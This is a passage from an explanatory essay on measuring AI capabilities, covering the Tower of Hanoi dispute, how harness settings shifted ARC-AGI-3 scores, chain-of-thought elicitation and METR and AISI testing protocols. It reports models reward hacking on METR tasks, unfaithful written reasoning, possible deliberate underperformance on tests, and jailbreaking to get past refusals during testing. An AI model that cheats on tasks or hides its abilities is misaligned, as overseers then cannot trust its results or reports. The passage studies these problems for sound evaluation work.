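Shojaee and colleagues gave models up to 64,000 tokens and asked for the complete list of moves. Accuracy fell as the number of disks increased, then collapsed to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit and do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

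Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. His reply, which Claude Opus largely wrote, made three main objections:

- Long solutions might not fit within the output limit. In one replication that someone posted on Twitter, a model stopped partway and explained that it wanted to avoid making the reply too long.
- The tests included impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.
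- Several models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. He ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

The objection was right that some versions of River Crossing have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, more than five pairs can't all get across. The revised Apple paper drops the larger versions but reports that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, though three pairs need only 11 moves.

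The objection about output length is much weaker. By Lawsen's own count, each move takes about 10 tokens, so eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000. Both fit within the 64,000-token limit, yet most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges this in a corrected version of his reply and argues instead that models stop before they have to, perhaps because they misjudge their own limits.

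Shojaee and colleagues answered by looking at where the mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that runs out of room, or decides not to write out the rest, should produce a correct list that ends too soon, so a wrong move this early needs another explanation.

Two later experiments also make a simple length limit an unlikely explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and found that no reply reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still struggled from about eight disks, and two copies working together struggled from four.

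Still, accuracy could collapse to zero even if the models understood the puzzle. A model that made one random mistake every 40 moves on average would complete all 255 moves correctly only about 0.2% of the time. Asking for a few moves at a time would not help much, because every move would still have to be right. Random mistakes can't be the full explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

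The River Crossing results don't support a general limit either. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved some with 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave few safe moves. It had little difficulty with two-person boats, although the models in the Apple paper mostly failed when three pairs had to cross using one.

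Whether a test should ask for a program depends on what it is meant to measure. Shojaee and colleagues argue that models have probably seen the standard program in training, so reproducing it is weak evidence that they can reason through the steps. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with tools such as a code interpreter. His approach is useful for finding out what a user could accomplish, while the Apple test gives fairly good evidence of how long early-2025 models can follow a procedure without tools.

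According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that he had meant his reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. People still cite it as a rebuttal, and its correct objection led Apple's researchers to change their paper.

### What the harness keeps between turns

In a task with many turns, a model can reason freely on every turn and still lose the benefit if the harness discards its reasoning before the next. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games made by the benchmark organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, not only on how many games it solves.

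OpenAI investigated after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. When that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

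OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the low scores came from the harness, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect when it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra.

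In September 2026, ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the Semi-Private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
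|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is about 36 points.

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort affected scores a great deal, but more effort didn't always raise them. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this dip, but with its private reasoning off, the model may have written more of its working in the notes, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of one another, so a tester who used only that harness might conclude that reasoning effort barely matters for these games.

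Retained reasoning may not explain the whole difference between the harnesses. They differ in at least two ways, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published scores with only one of them changed. In the row for no reasoning, the score is 61.5 points higher with the Provider Adapter. If that setting really switches private reasoning off, the adapter has little or no reasoning to preserve, so compaction, or some other difference in how the model keeps track of the game, would have to account for most of that gain.

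Keeping more context also made the tests cheaper. At maximum effort, the run cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter. Lower effort didn't save money in either harness. With the Standard harness, the medium-effort run cost $48,090, nearly twice as much as the maximum-effort run.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models, and plans to publish both scores. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can build, because it relies on features that OpenAI already offers to developers. Both scores are useful, but comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score gives a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from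 the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

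## Do the extra steps show the model's own ability?

A prompt can raise a model's score by letting the model use what it has already learned or by giving it new information. Critics of chain-of-thought testing object that a helpful prompt may supply the ability the test is meant to measure. If so, the answer-only score accurately measured the model's own ability.

The objection is stronger against prompts that include solved examples than against prompts that only tell the model to reason. A tester who adds "Let's think step by step" to a thousand different questions can't be passing on the answers, because every question gets the same five words. Solved examples don't contain the answers to new questions either, but they can contain a method, and a model that copies it may appear to have found it independently.

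### How a test can hide an ability

Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that babies may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that didn't require skilled hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, even though the shows hadn't taught them about gravity.

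Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack language than their inability to speak. Similarly, GPT-4 scored poorly under Wu and colleagues' changed rules even when it could write out its steps, which is better evidence of a missing ability than poor scores without those steps would be.

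Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, define *task demands* as challenges unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. For example, putting sums into a story changes the task demands of an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Hu and Frank gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of tests that differed in their task demands. In one pair, one test required the model to write the missing digits of a pattern, and the other only required it to give the right digits a higher probability than the other options.

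Scores were generally lower on the more demanding tests, and they usually dropped more for small models than for large ones. The link between model size and the drop in scores was statistically significant for three of the four kinds of task, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one.

But this is only indirect support for chain of thought. Hu and Frank didn't test it, and in their less demanding tests the model wrote nothing.

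People can also disagree about which demands of a test are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools.

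Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at the cause of the failure. If the cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds, the test has imposed a side demand. An answer-only maths test is hard to describe this way, since carrying out steps in order is a large part of doing maths. They classify such tests separately, as limiting how much computation the model can do.

The clearest example involves no written steps. Huginn is an experimental model that can refine its internal state over many rounds before it produces a word. It was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds, Huginn favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its input stayed the same, so the improvement came from the extra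 computation and not from a hint.

### Reasoning without a reasoning prompt

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found a way to get written reasoning from ordinary models without asking for it. A harness often uses *greedy decoding*, which means that it always takes the most probable next token. Wang and Zhou changed only how the harness chooses tokens. Their method, *chain-of-thought decoding*, works like this:

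1. The harness sends the question in a plain format, "Q:" followed by the question and then "A:". It includes no examples and doesn't ask for reasoning.
2. It takes the ten most probable first tokens of the reply, instead of only the top one.
3. The model continues from each of these tokens with greedy decoding, which produces ten different replies.
4. The harness finds the final answer in each reply and measures how confident the model was in it.
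5. It keeps the reply with the most confident answer.

To measure confidence, the harness looks at each token of the answer and subtracts the probability of the runner-up, *p*₂, from the probability of the most likely token, *p*₁. It then averages the differences:

confidence = average of (*p*₁ − *p*₂) over the answer's tokens

If the answer is 64, and the differences are 0.98 for "6" and 0.96 for "4", the confidence is 0.97.

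In one of Wang and Zhou's examples, a man buys 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs 60% of that. PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, answered $60 with greedy decoding, at a confidence of 0.029. Most of the alternative replies that Wang and Zhou print also gave $60. One began "We can calculate" and worked out the full price of 16 glasses, $80, and the discount on eight of them, $16. It reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

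A written calculation leaves little doubt about which number comes next, whereas several numbers may seem plausible to a model that is guessing. Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that the most confident of the ten replies contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. The table gives results for all of GSM8K:

| Method | PaLM-2 Large | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
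| Greedy decoding | 34.8% | 9.9% |
| Ten sampled replies and a vote | 40.6% | 12.9% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 63.2% | 25.1% |
| Greedy decoding with a step-by-step prompt | 75.1% | 17.5% |

Voting over ten sampled replies helped much less than chain-of-thought decoding, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. Most sampled replies were still direct answers, because these models strongly tended to start with one. With PaLM-2 Large, chain-of-thought decoding achieved about 70% of the gain from a prompt that asks for steps, and with Mistral-7B it did better than the prompt.

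This is strong evidence that the models could already reason through many of these problems. The input contained no hint, and the harness chose a reply without access to the right answer. The second condition is essential because giving credit for any correct reply among ten would reward guessing. On questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, choosing replies by confidence raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 57% to 95%, because the chosen replies tended to state the year first.

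The method worked less well on more artificial problems. On coin-flip questions, it raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin. In longer sums, it tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations. Wang and Zhou report that correct chains became hard to find once a problem took three or more steps. They say solved examples play more of a "teaching" role on such tasks, by showing the model how to keep track of each step. Their results support the objection for some of the tasks on which chain of thought is most impressive.

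### When the prompt does the work

Wei and colleagues wrote that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati questioned this optimism in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), using a simple planning problem. Several blocks lie on a table, and the model has to list the moves that stack them in a given order. It only needs to find which block goes at the bottom and add the others in turn.

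GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems when given only the question, and 5.0% when the prompt added "let's think step by step". It solved 6.9% with a worked example that recorded the position of the blocks before and after each move, and why the move was allowed. It solved 51.3% with examples of a method that works for any arrangement of blocks, and 59.3% with examples of the exact kind of problem in the test.

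Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came close to the full improvement. But in their figures, the broader prompt gave GPT-4 most of the same gain and helped Claude 3 Opus more than the specific one did (37.1% versus 24.5%). In both cases, the prompt still had to contain a method for moving blocks.

The models also didn't apply the method reliably to bigger problems. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the test stacks grew towards 20, although the procedure stays the same. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that models shown worked planning examples often copied the examples' style but still got the solution wrong.

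It also offers an explanation more favorable to the models, which is that worked examples that go straight to the answer may make a model less likely to try several routes or turn back. That could matter in harder planning problems, but it's less convincing for these stacking problems, which require neither.

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on tasks from the early chain-of-thought papers, with very different results:

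| Prompt | Coin flips | Joining last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8% | 48.2% |

Here the prompt taught the model very little, because the step-by-step phrase did about as well as worked examples, and it didn't matter much whether the examples were correct. So the model must already have had a method that worked on the shorter problems.

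These scores average over problems of many lengths. With worked examples, accuracy on coin flips stayed above 90% until the problems reached about 31 steps. In the letter-joining task, the advantage disappeared on longer lists of words, although the replies still contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed the style of the replies without teaching a general procedure.

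They also argue that accumulated slips can't explain such failures. In another task, they asked models to simplify long expressions made of one-digit sums. Five models correctly answered all 118 possible one-step sums when given them separately, yet GPT-4-Turbo failed on the longer expressions. This rules out weak arithmetic, but simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly, and a model can slip at either step.

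In these experiments, GPT-4-Turbo could reason through short coin-flip problems without being shown how, but GPT-4 mostly couldn't solve block-stacking problems until it was shown a method. Both models predate reasoning models, so we can't tell from the block results whether current models need the same help.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer by reasoning that makes no sense. In the Amazon study *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen gave 21 models 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. The models had to choose an answer and explain why it was right and the other options were wrong. When a model answered correctly, a Claude model compared its explanation with a reference explanation.

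When an answer counted only if the explanation was also right, scores fell by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions. Some fall was almost inevitable, because the stricter score can never be higher than the ordinary one. Guessing could account for much of the drop. If a model knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will score about 55%, and the extra 15 points will disappear once someone checks its reasoning.

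Some of the errors do matter for judging ability. In one case, a model worked out the wrong product of a chemical reaction but still counted the right number of oxygen atoms. In others, the model calculated a number that wasn't among the options, so it picked the closest. These correct answers are poor evidence that the model could solve the problems.

Other errors show only that a model explained itself badly. A model may know which cloud service to use and still fail to say what is wrong with each alternative. Zhang and Nguyen didn't count how often each kind of error occurred, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from missing ability. The choice of judge may also have affected the results, since Claude Sonnet models had the four smallest drops on GPQA and a Claude Sonnet model graded the answers. Because every model wrote out its reasoning, the study can't show whether writing it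 out helped.

Written reasoning may also leave out what led to the answer. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, as summarised by Stechly and colleagues, models became more likely to answer A when the answer to every solved example in the prompt was A. Their written reasoning didn't reflect this influence. Researchers call such reasoning *unfaithful*.

Turpin and colleagues mainly showed that a chain of thought isn't a reliable guide to why a model gave an answer. They didn't show that the model couldn't have solved the problem, or that written steps never help. A tester can avoid this particular influence by varying the position of the correct answer in the examples.

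How much the written steps matter probably depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes the link between a model's internal states and its written reasoning as largely opaque, and suggests that on simple tasks the model may have a rough representation of the outcome early on. Its answer could then depend less on the steps it writes. On He and colleagues' tracking problem, by contrast, accuracy fell to chance when filler replaced the steps, so the model must have been using them. Millière and Rathkopf also cite Dutta and colleagues, who examined a model's internals and found that it used its written steps to produce the final answer.

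A tester can therefore accept that steps help a model without believing everything written in them. If the model repeatedly solves new problems, that is evidence of its ability, even when its explanation is incomplete.

### Grading prompts by what they contain

A tester can measure how much a prompt contributes by running the same problems with increasing amounts of help. The table shows this for the blocks problems, using GPT-4's scores from Stechly and colleagues. The instructions in the table summarize what their prompts conveyed, mostly through solved examples.

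| What the prompt adds | Example | GPT-4's score | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task information | "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | The model can find a method and carry it out |
| A general method | "After each move, write down where everything is" | 6.9% | It can adapt the method to these problems |
| A method for this class of problem | "Put every block on the table, then build from the bottom up" | 51.3% | It can follow the procedure |
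| Part of the solution | "Start by putting block B on block A" | Not tested | It can finish what the tester began |

Given only the question, GPT-4 scored 3.8%. The first two kinds of help together added 3 points, and the method for moving blocks added another 44. So GPT-4 could often follow a method for these problems, but it rarely came up with one.

On coin flips, the step-by-step phrase alone raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 39 points, compared with 43 for correct worked examples. For text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues report gains of 61 points with the phrase and 75 with worked examples. Most of the improvement on these tasks therefore did not require worked examples.

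Testers can also use problems longer than the examples to see whether the model applies the method or only copies its outline. They can include examples with wrong steps, too. If those help as much as correct ones, the model is probably learning the format of the task from the examples, not how to solve it.

Help with the format may be fair, especially in comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. Lampinen made the comparison more even by giving the models a few examples. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

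How much a prompt helps also depends on what the model learned in training. One model may need to see a method in the prompt that another already knows because its developers trained it on many worked solutions. Further training by the tester, like solved examples, may teach an ability instead of revealing one.

### What the tester wants to know

Whether help in the prompt should count depends on the question that the test is meant to answer.

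**What could a user obtain from the model?** The test should allow any help that the user could also give, including a detailed method. Someone who pastes in a textbook procedure can use the result whether or not the model deserves the credit for it. If only an expert could write the prompt, the test shows what an expert could obtain, and a beginner might get much less unless someone publishes the prompt for others to copy.

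Only prompts with no task-specific guidance directly test what the model can work out without being told how. Chain-of-thought decoding is useful here because it doesn't ask the model to reason. A high score with worked examples can't settle the question, since the examples may have supplied the method.

To find out whether a model has good reasons for its answers, a tester has to grade the reasoning as well as the answer, as Zhang and Nguyen did. Good reasons matter for a tutor or a medical adviser, because people will rely on its explanations. They matter less when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program.

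Blocking reasoning is the right design for testing what a model can do in a single answer, or for testing a product that has to reply instantly. What the model can do in a single answer also matters to people who read its written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, because they need to know how much it can work out without writing anything down.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured this for maths problems. Without a chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The title makes the restriction clear.

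Even when a model must answer immediately, its score depends on the prompt. Greenblatt found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved scores, although this added no new information. A careful report of such a test would therefore describe the prompt and draw conclusions only about what the model did when it had to answer immediately.

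## How can testers draw out what a model can do?

Elicitation is mostly finding out why a model failed. The tester runs some tasks, reads the transcripts, removes whatever kept the model from showing its ability, and runs the tasks again. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a procedure for this in guidelines published in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in its protocol for elicitation experiments.

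### METR's guidelines

METR wrote its guidelines mainly for tests of agents. They are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without first doing all of that work. METR gives three reasons for not testing a model exactly as supplied. Someone might steal the model and modify it. Users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools. And a developer could have tuned the model to fail the test's particular tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact, which is harder to hide if the tester actively tries to draw the ability out.

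At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in a chain of thought, use a command line and see the results, and handle tasks too long to read all at once. METR also asks for basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. An answer-only test doesn't meet the chain-of-thought requirement. If the team has several versions of the model or the scaffold, it should use the one that scores highest.

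The team divides its tasks into a development set, which it can practise on, and a test set, which gives the final score. It then sorts the model's failures into three kinds:

| Failure | Examples | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A refusal; a bug that cuts off the instructions; an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
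| Real | Misunderstanding a technical idea; forgetting the goal | Make an honest effort to fix them | Leave them as failures |
| Trade-off | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out; doing sums without code when code would be safer | Fix the most important ones | Leave them, unless the team has chosen to treat them as spurious |

Testers need to treat trade-offs separately because a fix for one task can hurt performance on another. For example, telling a model to check its work less would help on tasks where it ran out of tokens but hurt on tasks that needed the checking.

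METR identifies spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct them. The failures should also recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably has a bad habit that a little training would remove, whereas one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement.

The team can stop working on the development tasks once it has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

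METR also lists warning signs to look for in the results:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- It solves a few very hard tasks, perhaps because a lucky guess can succeed.
- Its scores on one task swing widely, for example 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the software may sometimes crash.
- It does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, so the team may have tailored the set-up to the development tasks.
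- The total falls after the team excludes or reruns some attempts. Someone who wanted the model to look weak could produce this result.

In the final report, the team explains why each imperfect test run fell short and discusses any warning signs. It also states that it knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin it used is large enough. METR doesn't expect the team to prove that no such improvement exists, since another team that tried 100 strategies might find one. METR suggests asking another team to try.

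METR called all this "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or checked by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as described. In its *Resources*, a collection that includes the guidelines, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It also acknowledged that the final score will be too high if the team treats real failures as spurious, and too low if an easily fixed limit never shows up as a recognisable failure.

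### What METR has changed since

METR has kept the core of the method. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then runs the model six times on every task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. The process takes at least one to two weeks. This account doesn't mention fine-tuning, which the 2024 guidelines included in the basic set-up.

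METR now works much harder to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. When it tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR had another model screen 385 runs. That model flagged 27, and people judged 14 of those to be real reward hacks. Counting them as failures cut the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

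Seven months later, the result depended almost entirely on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, so the larger figure means little. But a team that decides what counts as cheating only after seeing the scores could choose almost any result.

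METR has also begun asking developers for written assurances. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. When outside testers say they know of no easy way to improve a model's performance, they are therefore relying partly on the developer's word.

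The work isn't getting easier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute treats each attempt at elicitation as an experiment. Its researchers measure a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study before the full comparison. To find out whether a Python tool helps, for example, they could run the same tasks with and without it and change nothing else. If they also rewrote the prompt, they couldn't tell which change had raised the score.

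AISI's teams report results in a consistent format and include techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Its checklist also covers elicitation itself, such as fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

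AISI also uses these experiments to estimate what different attackers could achieve. Attackers vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. If a model solves a task only inside an elaborate scaffold with several copies of itself, a novice probably can't get the same result, though a well-funded group might. Separate scores for each technique are more useful for this purpose than a single best score.

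*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends setting aside two to five tasks for informal exploration. Of the rest, 70–80% should go to a tuning set for choosing prompts and settings, and 20–30% to an evaluation set that the team doesn't look at until it has finished tuning. The paper refers readers to AISI's protocol for details. The Network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, describes tuning and reporting on the same tasks as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

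These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of tasks matters more. If there are only 60 questions and a quarter are used for evaluation, the evaluation set has 15 questions, and a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

METR's method doesn't fully keep to this strict separation, because it lets a team fix spurious failures on the test tasks after reading the transcripts. The simplest solution is to publish the scores from before and after the fixes, with a list of what changed.

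### A procedure for a small team

Combining the two documents gives a procedure with seven steps:

1. Decide whose use of the model the test should represent, such as an ordinary user, an expert or a well-funded attacker.
2. Divide the tasks into exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets, and define cheating.
3. Run a simple baseline on the tuning tasks and save every transcript.
4. Read the failures and fix the spurious ones.
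5. Add elicitation techniques one at a time, starting with the cheapest, and keep those that help.
6. When the score levels off, stop changing the set-up.
7. Run the baseline and the final set-up on the evaluation tasks, check the transcripts, and report both scores with all the settings.

Step 4 takes the most work. As UK AISI points out, a pass rate measures how often an agent fails but not why, and a refusal or trouble with a tool may not reflect a limit on its ability. But transcripts can be long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. For a collection that large, a team can have a language model search for refusals, crashes and cheating, then compare a sample of the model's labels with a person's.

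Testers can do much of the remaining work with free software. UK AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for running tests and recording the results, in May 2024. It has since published a guide to its own working methods, which *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes.

### Techniques, from cheapest to most expensive

The order is approximate, since a hundred attempts at a long task can cost more than connecting a simple tool.

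| Technique | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to reason, with maximum effort | A line in the prompt and a setting | Tasks on which reasoning lowers scores |
| Several prompt wordings | A few extra runs | Small differences may be luck |
| A larger token budget | More money and time | The model gets stuck or gives up early |
| Repeated sampling | Many attempts and a way to choose between them | The model makes the same mistake every time |
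| Tools and scaffolds | Programming work and a secure place to run code | The scaffold doesn't suit the model or the task |
| A version without refusals | The developer's help, or a way round the safeguards | Refusals weren't the problem |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model, examples and computing power | The training may teach the ability |

Maximum effort is a sensible default, but a lower setting is worth testing too, because GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 didn't rise steadily with effort. A team can try different wordings by editing the prompt by hand or asking a language model to improve it. Either way, the team should use the tuning tasks to choose the wording.

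More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two coding products with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, the simplest, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe asks one copy of the model for advice, has several others propose actions, and carries out the action that further copies rate highest. Claude Code and Codex have longer instructions, and each developer has optimised its product for its own models.

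Claude Code did not do significantly better than ReAct, nor did Codex do significantly better than Triframe. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code beat the same model with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 with Codex beat GPT-5 with Triframe in only 14.5%. This may be because both products mostly serve people who check in on the work. In the transcripts, GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. The researcher also found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored them.

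On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the harness that used OpenAI's own features did far better than the standard one. A team can use the tuning tasks to find out which kind of case it has.

If the transcripts contain refusals, the best remedy is a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual restrictions, and access to its raw chain of thought. Teams without such a version can try a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards. The International Network asks them to record the jailbreak methods they use and the effects. A long jailbreak may distract the model, so if the model then fails, it is hard to tell whether the jailbreak caused the failure.

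Fine-tuning can remove refusals and bad habits together, but few outside teams can train a developer's best model. The training examples should come from other tasks than those in the test. (How reliably fine-tuning and the cheaper techniques recover an ability that is known to exist is a separate question, which researchers have tested with password-locked models.)

### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is then

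1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has probability *p* = 0.1 of succeeding on each of *k* = 10 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model that usually fails can therefore be quite likely to succeed for someone who keeps trying.

Counting a model as successful if any of *k* attempts works is realistic when the user can recognise a success and failures do little harm. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run ten attacks on their own copy and keep the one that works. The count is misleading if the first failure would alert a defender, or if the user has ten sets of instructions and can't tell which one is right. The success rate of a single attempt is then a better guide.

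The formula applies to each task separately, and using it on an average score can give a result that is far too high. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third. Ten attempts would then solve about 67% of all the tasks, because more attempts don't help with the ones it always fails. But its average score would be 50%, and using that in the formula gives 99.9%.

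When nobody can check the answers, a tester can have the model answer the same question several times and take a *majority vote*, in which the most common answer wins. If a question has two options and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote over 11 independent attempts will be right about 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers that to about 25%. With many possible answers, the right one can win with a much smaller share of the votes, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

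### A worked example

A hypothetical team has 204 questions. In each, the model is given a short program with a bug and must say what number the program would print if the bug were fixed. The team uses four questions for exploration, 150 for tuning and 50 for evaluation, and gives the model one attempt at each. It starts with the instruction "reply with the number only". The table shows the scores on the tuning questions after each added change.

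| Change | Right, out of 150 | What the team found in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer-only) | 27 (18%) | Bare numbers with no working |
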